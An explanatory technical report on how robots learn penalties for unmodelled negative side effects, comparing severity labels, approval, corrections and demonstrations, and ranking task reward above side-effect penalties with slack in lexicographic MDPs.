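# Severity Labels and Feature Teaching for Penalising a Robot's Side Effects

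## Why a robot needs people to tell it which effects are bad

A robot that plans its own actions uses a model that describes the situations it can be in, the actions it can take, and what counts as doing well. Designers build that model around a task, so it can include everything the task requires and still omit things that the people in the room care about. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with a robot that has to push a box from one spot to another as quickly as possible. Its model covers how the box moves and how long each push takes, but not how the box affects a rug. The quickest route crosses the rug, so the robot takes that route and dirties the rug.

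The model in this example is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form for problems in which each choice affects the next. It has four parts, written ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states. A state describes the robot's situation at one moment, and each variable in the description is a state feature. In the simplest simulation of the box task, on a 15-by-15 grid, the features are the robot's two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In that simulation, an action succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot slides to the right. R(s, a) is the reward, a number for taking action a in state s. Every action takes one unit of time, so each has a reward of −1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

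A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Suppose the route over the rug takes ten steps and the way round it takes fourteen. Ignoring slips, the totals are −10 and −14, so the robot crosses the rug. It would do so even to save a single step, because the total doesn't include the dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same pattern with a robot that moves a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. It argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others, and that a robot optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

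### What counts as a negative side effect

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein define negative side effects as the undesired, unmodelled effects a robot's actions have in addition to the intended ones when it operates in surroundings nobody has fully described.

The word "intended" matters because many useful tasks are destructive. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contrasts a task that requires breaking eggs with a walk from A to B that has a vase on the shortest path. The robot should be free to break the eggs but should leave the vase intact. "Undesired" narrows the definition further, though some writers leave it out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines side effects as changes in the real world, whether or not they are negative. By that definition, a robot that happened to sweep up dust while pushing its box would also have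 caused a side effect. In this report, the term covers only undesired effects.

The formal version uses two functions. A trajectory ζ is the sequence of states and actions the robot passes through, and E is the environment. N(ζ, E) is the probability that a side effect occurs when the robot follows ζ in E. The second function gives the penalty for ζ in E, and it also depends on θ, a parameter for how much the user tolerates. The penalty includes θ because the same side effect, such as a dirty rug, matters more to some users than to others.

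Saisubramanian and her co-authors restrict their work to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They also assume that the effect always follows from certain actions in certain states, and that it does not stop the robot from finishing its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an earlier review article by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), gives examples of effects outside and within this restriction. A self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures falls outside it, and the remedy is to redesign the model and test it again at length. A car that splashes pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles falls within it, since the fault should be fixed but probably nobody will take the car off the road. The restriction is needed because the method puts the task first and reduces side effects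 second. That ordering is tolerable when the harm is to a rug, but Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it may have to change where safety is at stake.

### Why designers cannot write the list in advance

A designer can easily penalise any harm they foresee, for example by giving the robot a negative reward for knocking over a vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption.

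Designers miss some side effects partly because they focus on whether the model has the details relevant to the task, and the rug is irrelevant to moving a box. A robot that dirties the rug still passes every test of box delivery. More generally, according to the 2021 review, effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to spot at design time.

The robot will also be used in places its designers never saw. A team that tests on bare floors has no reason to think about rugs. Cultural differences between developers and users make such oversights more likely, as owners of some household robots have already found. In the notation above, the designer would need to know N for every E in which a customer might use the robot.

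Even a designer who foresaw the dirty rug would not know how heavily to penalise it, because people differ in what they will tolerate. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports a survey of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. About 77% were willing to tolerate the household robot's side effects, such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For the car, 88% would accept a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would accept hard braking at stop signs. When the respondents rated their tolerance of the household robot from 1 to 5, about a third chose 1 or 2. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because all the respondents were over 30 and were reacting to descriptions rather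 than to side effects in their own homes, but the disagreement among them is harder to dismiss. A penalty for wet walls that suits the tolerant majority will be too low for roughly one household in four.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising all change, which would spare the designer from listing bad effects, but found it awkward. A robot penalised for every departure from the initial state will resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still is better, but the result still depends on how the model describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The 2018 paper with the eggs and the vase balances such a penalty against the task reward, so the robot will break the eggs for a large gain but will not walk through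 the vase for a small one. However, this does not separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and Saisubramanian and colleagues object that penalties of this type may also punish positive side effects because they do not account for human preferences.

So people have to provide this information, largely after deployment. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposes that the robot learn a function that assigns each state and action a penalty for side effects, and keep it separate from the reward for the task. The robot can also gather the data by exploring on its own. This saves the user's time, but if the robot explores in a simulator, a designer still has to specify the penalties there.

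### An unknown penalty and a missing feature

"Incomplete model" covers two different defects, and the kind of help that repairs one is close to useless for the other.

In the first case, the robot's state includes the type of surface under it. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this richer description in their main box-pushing simulation, with four features: the two coordinates, whether the robot is pushing the box, and the surface. The robot can now distinguish pushing on the rug from pushing on bare floor, but it has no reason to prefer one to the other, since both have a reward of −1. The 2021 review describes a similar case, in which a robot observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable. The robot is missing the penalty, which a person, called the annotator, can supply through a severity label, a statement of how bad the side effect of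 an action in a state is. If the annotator labels pushing on the rug as "severe", the robot can attach that label to the combination of pushing and rug, and so apply it to every other cell of this rug and to rugs in other rooms.

Without the surface feature, the model describes a push on the rug and a push on bare floor identically, apart from their coordinates. The annotator accurately labels the first "severe" and the second "none", but to the robot these labels contradict each other. The robot might average them, and Saisubramanian and colleagues do suggest using an expected penalty where one state in the model stands for several situations in the world. But averaging adds the same penalty to every push, on the rug or off it, so the robot still takes the ten-push route across the rug instead of the fourteen-push route around it. More labels would refine the average without changing the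 route.

The robot could use the coordinates to learn, cell by cell, where pushing is bad. This is only a partial solution, because what the robot learns becomes wrong when somebody moves the rug and doesn't apply to the next room. In the paper's simulation, the robot learns penalties from features that exclude the coordinates.

This second defect is a missing feature, something that matters to the person but that the robot's model doesn't represent. A person can't use a severity label to penalise changes in a feature the model lacks. A general penalty on change also fails, because a robot with no feature for the rug detects no change when the rug gets dirty. Someone has to add the feature to the model, for instance by guiding the robot through a feature trace, a sequence of states that runs from where a concept applies strongly to where it does not.

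A single side effect can involve both defects. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) treats breaking a vase on a carpet as mild and breaking one on a hard surface as severe. A robot with a feature for vases and none for flooring could learn from labels that broken vases are bad, but not which ones are worse. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the model has all the information the task needs and lacks only unrelated details. In practice, those missing details cannot include the features that predict the harm, because learning from labels requires those features to be in the state already. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this requirement among the limitations of their approach.

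### Effects the robot can avoid and effects it cannot

A side effect is avoidable in a given environment if at least one policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. For example, dirtying a rug in the middle of the room is avoidable because the box can go around it. If the rug covers the whole floor, dirtying it is unavoidable because the box must cross some of it to reach its goal.

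Whether a side effect can be avoided depends on the robot's abilities as well as its surroundings. According to the 2021 review, the side effects of driving through puddles are unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles. The driving simulation in the 2022 paper also has puddles, but all its side effects are avoidable because the car doesn't splash if it slows down.

Avoiding a side effect can make the robot much worse at its task. If going round the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer some dirt. The robot's slack is the amount of task performance it may give up to reduce side effects. When side effects are unavoidable, it helps to tell the robot how bad each option is, so that it can pick the mildest. People can also change the room. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest laying a protective sheet over the rug, which removes the problem even for a robot with no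 feature for rugs. About 74% of their household respondents were willing to do this kind of thing.

### One step or a whole sequence

In all the cases so far, a single action in a single state causes damage that shows at once. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such side effects Markovian, and their method for learning from feedback covers only these. Anand and Saisubramanian put this restriction in their definition of side effects by adding the word "immediate".

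Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, study the wider class, in which severity can depend on the entire trajectory. Suppose the box is clean and a muddy doormat lies on one of the routes. Pushing the box over the doormat does no harm, and neither does pushing a clean box over the rug, but doing the first and then the second ruins the rug. Fixed penalties for the separate steps cannot express this. Each step is harmless without the other, so each penalty must be zero, and the total is then zero even when the robot ruins the rug.

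Adding the state feature "the box is muddy" would make this a single-step effect again, because pushing a muddy box on a rug is bad however the box got muddy. It would also double the number of states. Low and colleagues warn that enlarging the state this way can make the robot's main task computationally difficult, may introduce new risks and may require extensive data collection. They also warn that nobody knows beforehand which side effects the larger state should account for. They prefer to label whole trajectories with categories ranging from no side effect to severe.

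To a robot that does not represent mud, the same push on the doormat is harmless on Monday and severe on Tuesday, and the difference appears to come from something that happened earlier. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also observe that when a model includes only features of the task, a side effect may seem to depend on the whole sequence of events only because the state description leaves out relevant features.

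## How severity labels become a penalty and a plan

People's answers can correct the robot's behaviour if its state includes the features that predict a harm. The answers cover a limited number of situations, so the robot first has to use them to estimate a penalty for every situation. It then has to weigh those penalties against a task reward in different units, such as minutes. In 2020 Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed a procedure for both steps. The robot collects answers about side effects, fits a model that predicts a penalty from state features, and plans again using both the predicted penalties and its original reward.

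### From answers to a penalty function

In the simplest version, the robot picks a state and an action at random, such as pushing the box north from a particular cell of the rug, and the annotator gives the exact penalty for that pair. The robot repeats this with new pairs until it has used up its query budget. Because random picks don't favour any part of the room, the learned penalties approach the true ones as the budget grows. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this version as an upper bound on what feedback can achieve, but they call it unrealistic because people can rarely put an exact figure on an arbitrary action. In their experiments, a simulated annotator supplies the figure.

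Both test domains are 15-by-15 grids. In box-pushing, the floor has several types of surface. Pushing the box on the first type is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10, and pushing it on the second is a mild one with a penalty of 5. Everything else has a penalty of 0, including crossing either surface without the box. The robot learns from two features, whether it is pushing the box and what surface it is on. In driving, a car moves in four directions at low or high speed. A slow move has an action cost of 2, and a fast one has a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which has a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The robot learns from its speed and the presence of puddles and pedestrians. Each domain has five instances with different layouts.

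The robot fits a random forest to the answers to get a penalty function that also covers pairs it never asked about. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. One tree might split the labelled pairs by whether the robot is pushing, then by surface, and predict the average penalty within each group. The forest averages the predictions of its trees. Saisubramanian and colleagues choose the forest's settings by trying random combinations and scoring each one with three-fold cross-validation. They fit the forest on two thirds of the data, predict the remaining third, and repeat until each third has been held out once. They keep the settings with the smallest mean squared error.

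This is easy to learn because three surfaces and two values for pushing allow only six combinations of features, and 500 random answers were enough to reduce side effects substantially. A real living room would have far more combinations, many of which would rarely appear in a random sample.

A forest fitted this way can return any number, so a robot with few answers may assign 7 to a push that deserves 10. In their later work, Anand and Saisubramanian have the forest predict a category (none, mild or severe), then convert it to 0, 5 or 10. This is easier for the annotator, who supplies a severity label and leaves the numbers to the designer.

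The sizes of the penalties still affect which route the robot takes. The planner adds up penalties along a route, so with a penalty of 5 for a mild effect and 10 for a severe one, one severe effect counts the same as two mild ones. The robot would therefore choose one severe push (10) over three mild pushes (15). If the designer had set the severe penalty at 20, it would choose the three mild pushes. The annotators' labels don't determine which choice is right.

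### Putting the task first

The robot now has two reward functions, which Saisubramanian and colleagues combine by ranking them. They use the lexicographic Markov decision process with slack, which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Likewise, the planner uses its second objective only to choose among policies that are good enough on the first.

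For a robot with side effects, the augmented model is ⟨S, A, T, R, o, δ⟩. The states S, actions A and transition probabilities T are the same as in the robot's original model. R now consists of the original task reward, R₁, and the learned penalty, R₂. The ordering o puts the task first (o₁ ≻ o₂), and δ ≥ 0 is the slack. Because R₁ is kept separate, learning about rugs cannot change the reward for delivering boxes, which designers have already tested.

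Without slack, the robot may avoid the rug only if another route is exactly as fast. Wray and colleagues added slack because they found a plain lexicographic order too rigid to allow any trade between objectives. In their driving simulation, a driver who is not tired gives up as much as ten seconds of expected travel time to include more roads where the car can drive itself.

Slack can be defined in two ways, which behave differently. The more natural way is to apply it to the whole journey. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) does this for stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Let V₁*(s₀) be the lowest possible expected task cost from the starting state s₀, and let V₁^π(s₀) be the expected task cost of a policy π from that state. The policy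 is acceptable if V₁^π(s₀) − V₁*(s₀) ≤ δ, where δ is the slack. The planner picks the acceptable policy with the lowest expected penalty.

Suppose the robot has three routes, with no slips or discounting. Route 1 takes 6 steps and includes two severe pushes, for a penalty of 20. Route 2 takes 8 steps and includes one mild push, for a penalty of 5. Route 3 takes 10 steps and has no side effects.

| Slack | Acceptable routes | Choice | Steps | Penalty |
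|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Route 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | Route 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | Route 3 | 10 | 0 |

With a slack of 6, the robot would still take route 3 rather than add two more steps, because the planner breaks ties on the penalty in favour of the task.

With a slack of 1, a robot that always follows the same route has to take route 1, because no detour adds just one step. But a robot that tosses a coin between routes 1 and 2 averages 7 steps, which is within the slack, and a penalty of 12.5, which is much better than route 1's 20. Miura and colleagues use a similar two-path example to show that randomised policies can beat fixed ones in this setting. Fixed policies are easier for people to interpret, but finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently on every large problem.

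### Restricting one action at a time

The other way to apply slack works state by state. Let Q₁(s, a) be the expected discounted task reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can on the task. The planner first solves for the task alone, then keeps only the actions that lose little compared with the best one:

A₂(s) = {a ∈ A : max over a′ of Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, where η = (1 − γ)δ.

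It then minimises the penalty using only the actions in A₂(s). The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Saisubramanian and colleagues set it to 0.95, so η is a twentieth of δ.

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the robot's total discounted loss within its slack δ, even if the robot gives up the full η at every step forever. In that worst case, the loss is η + γη + γ²η + …, a geometric series that sums to η / (1 − γ). Setting η = (1 − γ)δ makes the sum exactly δ.

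But most detours don't spread their loss evenly over an endless series of steps. In the three-route example, a slack of 4 gives η = 0.2. Where the routes part, turning towards route 3 commits the robot to four extra steps, a loss of about 2.7 after discounting. This is far more than 0.2, so the rule removes the turn and the robot crosses the rug, even though the slack is large enough for the clean route.

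Miura and colleagues make this criticism in general terms, arguing that restricting actions locally rules out too much and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In one of their racetrack simulations, the local method gave up no time to improve the other objectives, though the outcomes differed little. They keep to the whole-journey definition by solving a series of constrained problems. They first find the best task cost, then minimise the penalty while keeping the task cost within δ of that best. Wray and colleagues say users can relax their bound in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues state the strict rule, but their planner presumably applied it more loosely, because their simulated robots avoid side effects with the slack available, which would be very difficult under the strict rule.

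### How much slack to allow

Slack normally depends on what the user will tolerate, but few users could name a figure without knowing what it buys. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore give an algorithm for the smallest slack that avoids every side effect:

1. Solve the original model for the task alone and record the expected cost from the starting state.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to zero.
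3. Solve the task again with the actions that are left.
4. If a solution exists, return the absolute difference between the two costs. Otherwise return infinity.

With the three routes, the first cost is 6 and the second is 10, so the algorithm returns a slack of 4. Less slack would exclude the lowest-cost clean route, and more is unnecessary. The guarantee depends on exact solutions and on knowing which actions have side effects. If the robot's penalty function wrongly gave mild pushes a penalty of 0, step 2 would still allow route 2. The robot would then compute a slack of 2 and take route 2 as if it were clean.

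The algorithm also doesn't check whether the last bit of slack reduces the penalty enough to justify the extra steps. The first two extra steps cut the penalty by 15 and the next two by only 5, but the algorithm allows all four because its goal is to reach zero. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that many users would reject such a trade. Users who find the computed slack too large have to set a lower one themselves.

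The algorithm returns infinity when side effects are unavoidable, because disabling the harmful actions leaves no way to deliver the box. The planner can't use infinite slack, since the robot could then keep the rug clean by never delivering anything. For these cases the paper sets the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because the algorithm's answers for avoidable side effects were typically within 15%.

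That figure describes their grids, and nothing suggests it would suit a house. It allows six extra steps on a forty-step task but only 0.9 of a step on the six-step task above, which is too little for any detour. The evidence for it also comes from one domain. In 2020 Saisubramanian and colleagues reported similar results for unavoidable effects in driving, but in 2022 they left driving out because all its side effects are avoidable.

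They also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the value the algorithm returned, in problems with avoidable side effects. Penalties in these grids tended to fall as the slack grew, while the task cost hardly changed. The method has had little testing on problems where avoiding harm raises the task cost a lot, which is where the choice of slack would matter most.

### Ranking the objectives or adding them up

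An alternative is a weighted sum, in which the robot minimises steps + w × penalty for some weight w. The totals for the three routes are then 6 + 20w, 8 + 5w and 10. Route 1 has the lowest total when w is below about 0.13, route 2 when w is between about 0.13 and 0.4, and route 3 when w is above 0.4. Each choice in the table can therefore be produced by some value of w, and any standard planner can do the calculation.

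Choosing w, the exchange rate between minutes and dirt, is difficult. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such weights need much tuning and may give no guarantee about the task. Slack is in the same units as the task, so an owner can allow "up to four extra steps" without deciding how many steps a stain is worth. Miura and colleagues think the choice of method depends on what people know beforehand. A weighted sum suits people who know the exact trade-off. People who know a firm limit on each cost can impose it as a constraint, though a limit that is too tight leaves the robot with no solution. A ranking with slack suits people who know which objective comes first and how much worse they will let it get.

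The two methods don't always produce the same policies either. Suppose route 2 had a penalty of 12 instead of 5. With a slack of 2, a planner limited to fixed routes would still choose it. No weight w would make route 2 the best choice under a weighted sum, because it beats route 1 only if w is above 0.25 and route 3 only if w is below about 0.17. Wray and colleagues prove a related result for models whose priorities change from state to state. In their four-state example, no single set of weights produces the policy that the rankings require.

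A small enough weight reproduces a strict ranking for these three routes, but how small depends on the routes, so a new room may need a new weight. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use the theory of rational preference to identify a condition under which no single reward number can represent someone's preferences in a Markov decision process and a two-dimensional reward is necessary. Their result supports ranked rewards as a coherent way to describe what a person wants, but it does not show that household owners want the task ranked first.

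Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared the two methods in simulation. Their weighted-sum baseline adapts the 2018 method that weighs a penalty on change against the task reward. It maximises r − βd, where r is the task reward and d is how much worse the action's side effect is than the side effect of doing nothing. They tested values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. The baseline did poorly when d came from a penalty function learned through random queries, however many queries the robot made. It did much better with a perfect model of the side effects, and sometimes performed almost as well as an ideal planner that knew every side effect in advance.

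The ranked planner did well with penalties learned from the same kind of query, so label quality can't be the whole explanation. One possibility is that a weighted sum is sensitive to the size of the penalties, whereas a ranking with a fixed slack depends only on which acceptable policy has the lowest total penalty. Suppose the learned penalties came out at a tenth of their true size, giving the three routes penalties of 2, 0.5 and 0. With β at 0.8, the weighted sums would be 7.6, 8.4 and 10, and a robot minimising the weighted sum would cross the rug. A ranked planner with a slack of 4 would still take route 3. The paper doesn't give this or any other diagnosis.

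One reason to be careful with the comparison is that the authors had to modify the baseline, because its original assumptions didn't hold in their setting. Another is that the ranked planner got its slack from an algorithm that takes the true side effects as an input. If the authors gave it the true side effects in the experiments, the ranked planner had information that the baseline lacked.

Later work from the same line of research suggests that learned penalties can work in a weighted sum. Anand and Saisubramanian set both weights to 1 and report that their robots consistently reduce side effects in four simulated domains. They simulated the feedback in three of these and used recordings of human players' moves and gaze for the fourth, an Atari game. But in a domain where the robot has to pass vases, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 for a robot that ignored side effects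 to 63. In outdoor navigation it rose from about 36 to 49. Both domains had unavoidable side effects, and both increases were far above the 15% that the earlier work allowed in such cases. A weighted sum allows a detour of any cost if the reduction in penalty outweighs it.

Computing time matters less to the choice. On road maps of ten American cities, Wray and colleagues found that their ranked planner was slower than a weighted one on the same processor, taking about 8% longer for Boston and more than four times as long for Austin. On the larger maps, the ranked planner ran faster on a graphics processor than the weighted one had on the original processor.

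### When the task should not come first

A designer who ranks the task first assumes that no side effect is bad enough to justify exceeding the slack. If the penalty on route 1 were 2,000 instead of 20, a robot with a slack of 0 would still take that route, because route 2 is two steps slower. Even the worst label annotators can give would not allow the robot one extra step. This is a reasonable way to keep deliveries predictable when the side effect is a dirty rug, but it would be indefensible if the label stood for an injured pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are not safety-critical.

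A weighted sum would reflect the 2,000, but it would also allow an injury if that saved enough time. For serious harm, it is safer to prohibit the action or reverse the ranking. Wray and colleagues give safety first and cost second as a natural example of a lexicographic order.

Reversing the ranking also has a drawback, because the robot may never reach its goal. Miura and colleagues prove that a ranked problem has an optimal policy that reaches the goal if never arriving has an infinite cost under the first objective. Time meets this condition because every wasted step adds to the total, but side effects don't because a robot that stands still causes none. With harm ranked first, a robot facing only harmful routes does best by staying where it is. That may be right for safety-critical effects, but it would make a robot useless if the worst it could do was muddy a rug. Saisubramanian and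 colleagues describe an earlier method, by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, in which the agent stops operating if it finds that side effects are unavoidable.

One solution is to let the ranking depend on where the robot is. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) simulates an underwater robot that collects chemical samples and deposits them. Over most of the map, the task comes first, then avoiding coral damage, then limiting battery use. When the robot carries a sample near coral, avoiding damage comes first and the task second.

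Joining separately planned regions can trap the robot, because one region's policy may send it across a boundary and the next region's policy may send it back. Rustagi and colleagues look for states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, then replan the lower-priority regions without changing the plans for higher-priority ones. This raised the share of underwater trials in which the robot reached its goal from about 88% to 100%. In those trials, the robot was told which ranking applied in each state. When it had to infer this from ten simulated expert demonstrations, it reached the goal in about 97% of underwater trials but only about 63% of trials in a taxi simulation.

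## What finer and coarser labels tell the planner

A robot that prioritises its task rules out routes that take too long, then chooses the remaining route with the lowest total penalty. Its choice depends on how much it learns about each step from an annotator's answers. An annotator who sees the robot about to push a box onto a rug could rate the damage with a number, call it severe, object without saying how bad it is, or tell the robot to push the box somewhere else. These query formats lead to different penalty functions, and sometimes to different routes.

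### How each answer becomes a penalty

An exact penalty carries the most information, and the robot uses it unchanged. A severity label is coarser because it sorts side effects into groups. If scuffing a floor deserved a penalty of 4 and dirtying a doormat a penalty of 6, an annotator might call both mild, and the robot would assign each a penalty of 5.

When giving approval feedback, an annotator can only approve or disapprove of an action. Saisubramanian and colleagues simulate a strict version, in which the annotator disapproves of every action that has a side effect, and a lenient version, in which the annotator disapproves only of actions with severe side effects. Approved actions get a penalty of 0, and disapproved actions get a fixed penalty k, set to the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 in both of their domains. A mild push therefore gets the same penalty as a severe one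 under strict approval, but no penalty under lenient approval, just like a push on bare floor.

Strict and lenient approval labels are both coarser than a severity label, but neither is coarser than the other. Strict approval groups mild side effects with severe ones, while lenient approval groups them with the absence of side effects. Together, an annotator's strict and lenient labels for the same push determine its severity label.

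For corrections, the robot follows its original policy while the annotator watches. If the robot is about to do something unacceptable, the annotator stops it and names an acceptable action. The robot gives that action a penalty of 0 and every other action in that state a penalty of k. Any action the annotator allows also gets 0. In a cell with four possible moves, one correction produces four labels, but some may be wrong. If the box could go round the rug on either side and the annotator says "left", the robot learns that going right is as bad as going straight on. If every action has a side effect, the annotator names the least harmful one, and the robot records it as harmless.

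For demonstrations, the annotator performs the whole task, and the robot compares each step with what its own policy would have done in that state. It labels its own action 0 where the two agree and k where they differ. The robot doesn't imitate the person, but it assumes that every difference is meant to avoid a side effect. If a demonstrator turns left out of habit where the robot would have gone straight, the robot learns that going straight does damage. States outside the demonstrated routes get no label.

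Some of these formats can include severity. Anand and Saisubramanian include an annotated correction, in which the person also states how severe the rejected action's effect would have been. They also test a ranking format, in which the person picks the safer of two actions. The robot marks the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable, even if both were harmless and the person chose at random.

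### When severity changes the route

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. Route A takes 10 steps and crosses two severe cells, for a true penalty of 20. Route B takes 11 steps and crosses three mild cells, for a true penalty of 15. The slack is three steps, so both routes are acceptable. A third route, C, takes 13 steps and has no side effects. The table gives the penalty the robot would learn for each route if it had labels for every cell.

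| Format | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice without C | Choice with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty or severity label | 20 | 15 | 0 | B | C |
| Strict approval | 20 | 30 | 0 | A | C |
| Lenient approval | 20 | 0 | 0 | B | B |

With strict approval and no route C, the robot takes route A, the more damaging route, because it counts bad cells, and route A has two while route B has three. Changing k wouldn't help, because route B's penalty would still be one and a half times route A's whether k was 1 or 1,000.

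Once route C is available, strict approval works as well as exact penalties. A route has a total penalty of 0 only if the annotator approves of every step, and yes-or-no answers are enough to establish that. If such a route exists within the slack, the robot doesn't need to know how bad the other routes are.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) uses feedback that labels actions only as safe or unsafe. Bennett, Misra and Kallus point out that safety feedback often takes this form, particularly when it comes from human experts. Under certain technical assumptions, they prove that their algorithm, which uses no information about degrees of harm, never takes an unsafe action during training and very probably returns a safe policy that is close to the best one.

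Lenient approval fails in the opposite case. The robot treats routes B and C as equally clean and breaks the tie in favour of the task, so it takes B and crosses three mild cells to save two steps that the owner was willing to give up. More labels or more slack would not help, because the annotator never objects to mild damage. Without route C, the robot makes the right choice under lenient approval, but it would also have chosen B if B had crossed thirty mild cells and stayed within the slack.

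### What the simulations found

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these formats in their box-pushing and driving grids, with simulated annotators and budgets of up to 7,000 queries. For each format, they averaged the side-effect penalty over 100 trials of planning and acting. When side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest queries. Strict approval of randomly chosen actions and exact penalties both reduced side effects substantially within about 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the robot learned nothing about mild effects. These results roughly match the route example when a clean route is available.

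Demonstrations sometimes left side effects in place however large the budget was. According to the paper, the demonstrations contained too few examples of bad actions and no information about states the demonstrator hadn't visited. Some demonstrated actions also exceeded the robot's slack, so they showed the robot a harmless option that it wasn't allowed to take. Even so, demonstrations were better than no feedback.

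To test unavoidable side effects, the researchers used box-pushing layouts in which no path to the goal stayed on the harmless surface. Most formats performed much as before, but strict approval got worse because it couldn't separate mild effects from severe ones. Demonstrations improved to match the other formats. The paper doesn't explain this improvement. One possible reason is that a demonstrator who has to cross something will choose the mildest crossing, which gives information about relative severity that a series of disapprovals doesn't.

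These results come from annotators that never made mistakes. A real person asked for exact figures might say 7 one day and 10 the next, so some of the extra detail would be noise. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, prefer yes-or-no answers for this reason, citing earlier evidence that people are less consistent when they give numbers. A three-level severity label is more detailed than a yes-or-no answer but less detailed than an exact figure, and neither paper measured how consistently people would use one.

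Later simulations give severity labels less support. Anand and Saisubramanian compared plain approval with approval plus a severity label in several domains, and found that the two performed similarly and both needed many queries. Two of those domains had both mild and severe unavoidable side effects, which is where severity labels ought to help.

They don't say why the labels made so little difference. Severity changes the robot's choice only if the mildest route differs from the one with the fewest bad steps, which may seldom have happened in their layouts. Three categories also take more examples to learn than two. Another of their results suggests that severity does matter, since a competing method caused more side effects, especially unavoidable ones, and they attribute this to its failure to model the penalties for mild and severe effects fully. But that method also chose its queries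 differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of severity. The case for severity labels rests mainly on the logic of the route example and on one grid domain where strict approval did worse.

### Which states the labels come from

The formats also differ in which states they cover. When the robot asks for approval or an exact penalty, the states are picked at random, so no part of the grid is favoured. Corrections and demonstrations produce labels along a route, so neighbouring labels are related and large areas may have none. This sampling bias adds to the errors the robot makes when it assumes that every uncorrected alternative is bad.

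Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped how often each format led to a query in each part of the driving grid. The randomly sampled formats covered the most of the grid, and the researchers credit this for their better performance. But corrections needed the fewest queries despite their bias, so wide coverage can't be the only thing that matters. Corrections concentrate on the states the robot passes through on its way to the goal, whereas a random query may concern a state the robot will never enter.

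The paper's tests of autonomous exploration support this explanation. The robot explored a simulator that returned exact penalties. At each step it took a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and otherwise followed its original policy. Exploration had the narrowest coverage of any method, mostly around the original route, yet it did as well as random queries for exact penalties when side effects were unavoidable. The researchers suggest that knowing about the area around the original route is often enough.

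The narrow coverage worked partly because the grids are uniform. Whichever route the robot takes after replanning, it meets the same three types of surface, so labels from the old route still apply. In a house, the new route might go through a room with a type of floor that no label covers. A robot trained on corrections would then be guessing, whereas random queries might have covered that floor.

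### One label for many steps

An annotator can also give one label to a whole stretch of the robot's behaviour. Chirra and colleagues use such labels in reinforcement learning, where the robot improves its policy through trial and error. The annotator watches a recorded trajectory, the system divides it into segments, and the annotator marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe.

The robot still needs a cost for each step. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. For long segments that product shrinks towards zero, which makes learning unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore copy the segment's label to every step in it and train a classifier on the result. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments:

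p(safe) = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances).

The robot treats the step as unsafe if this is below one half.

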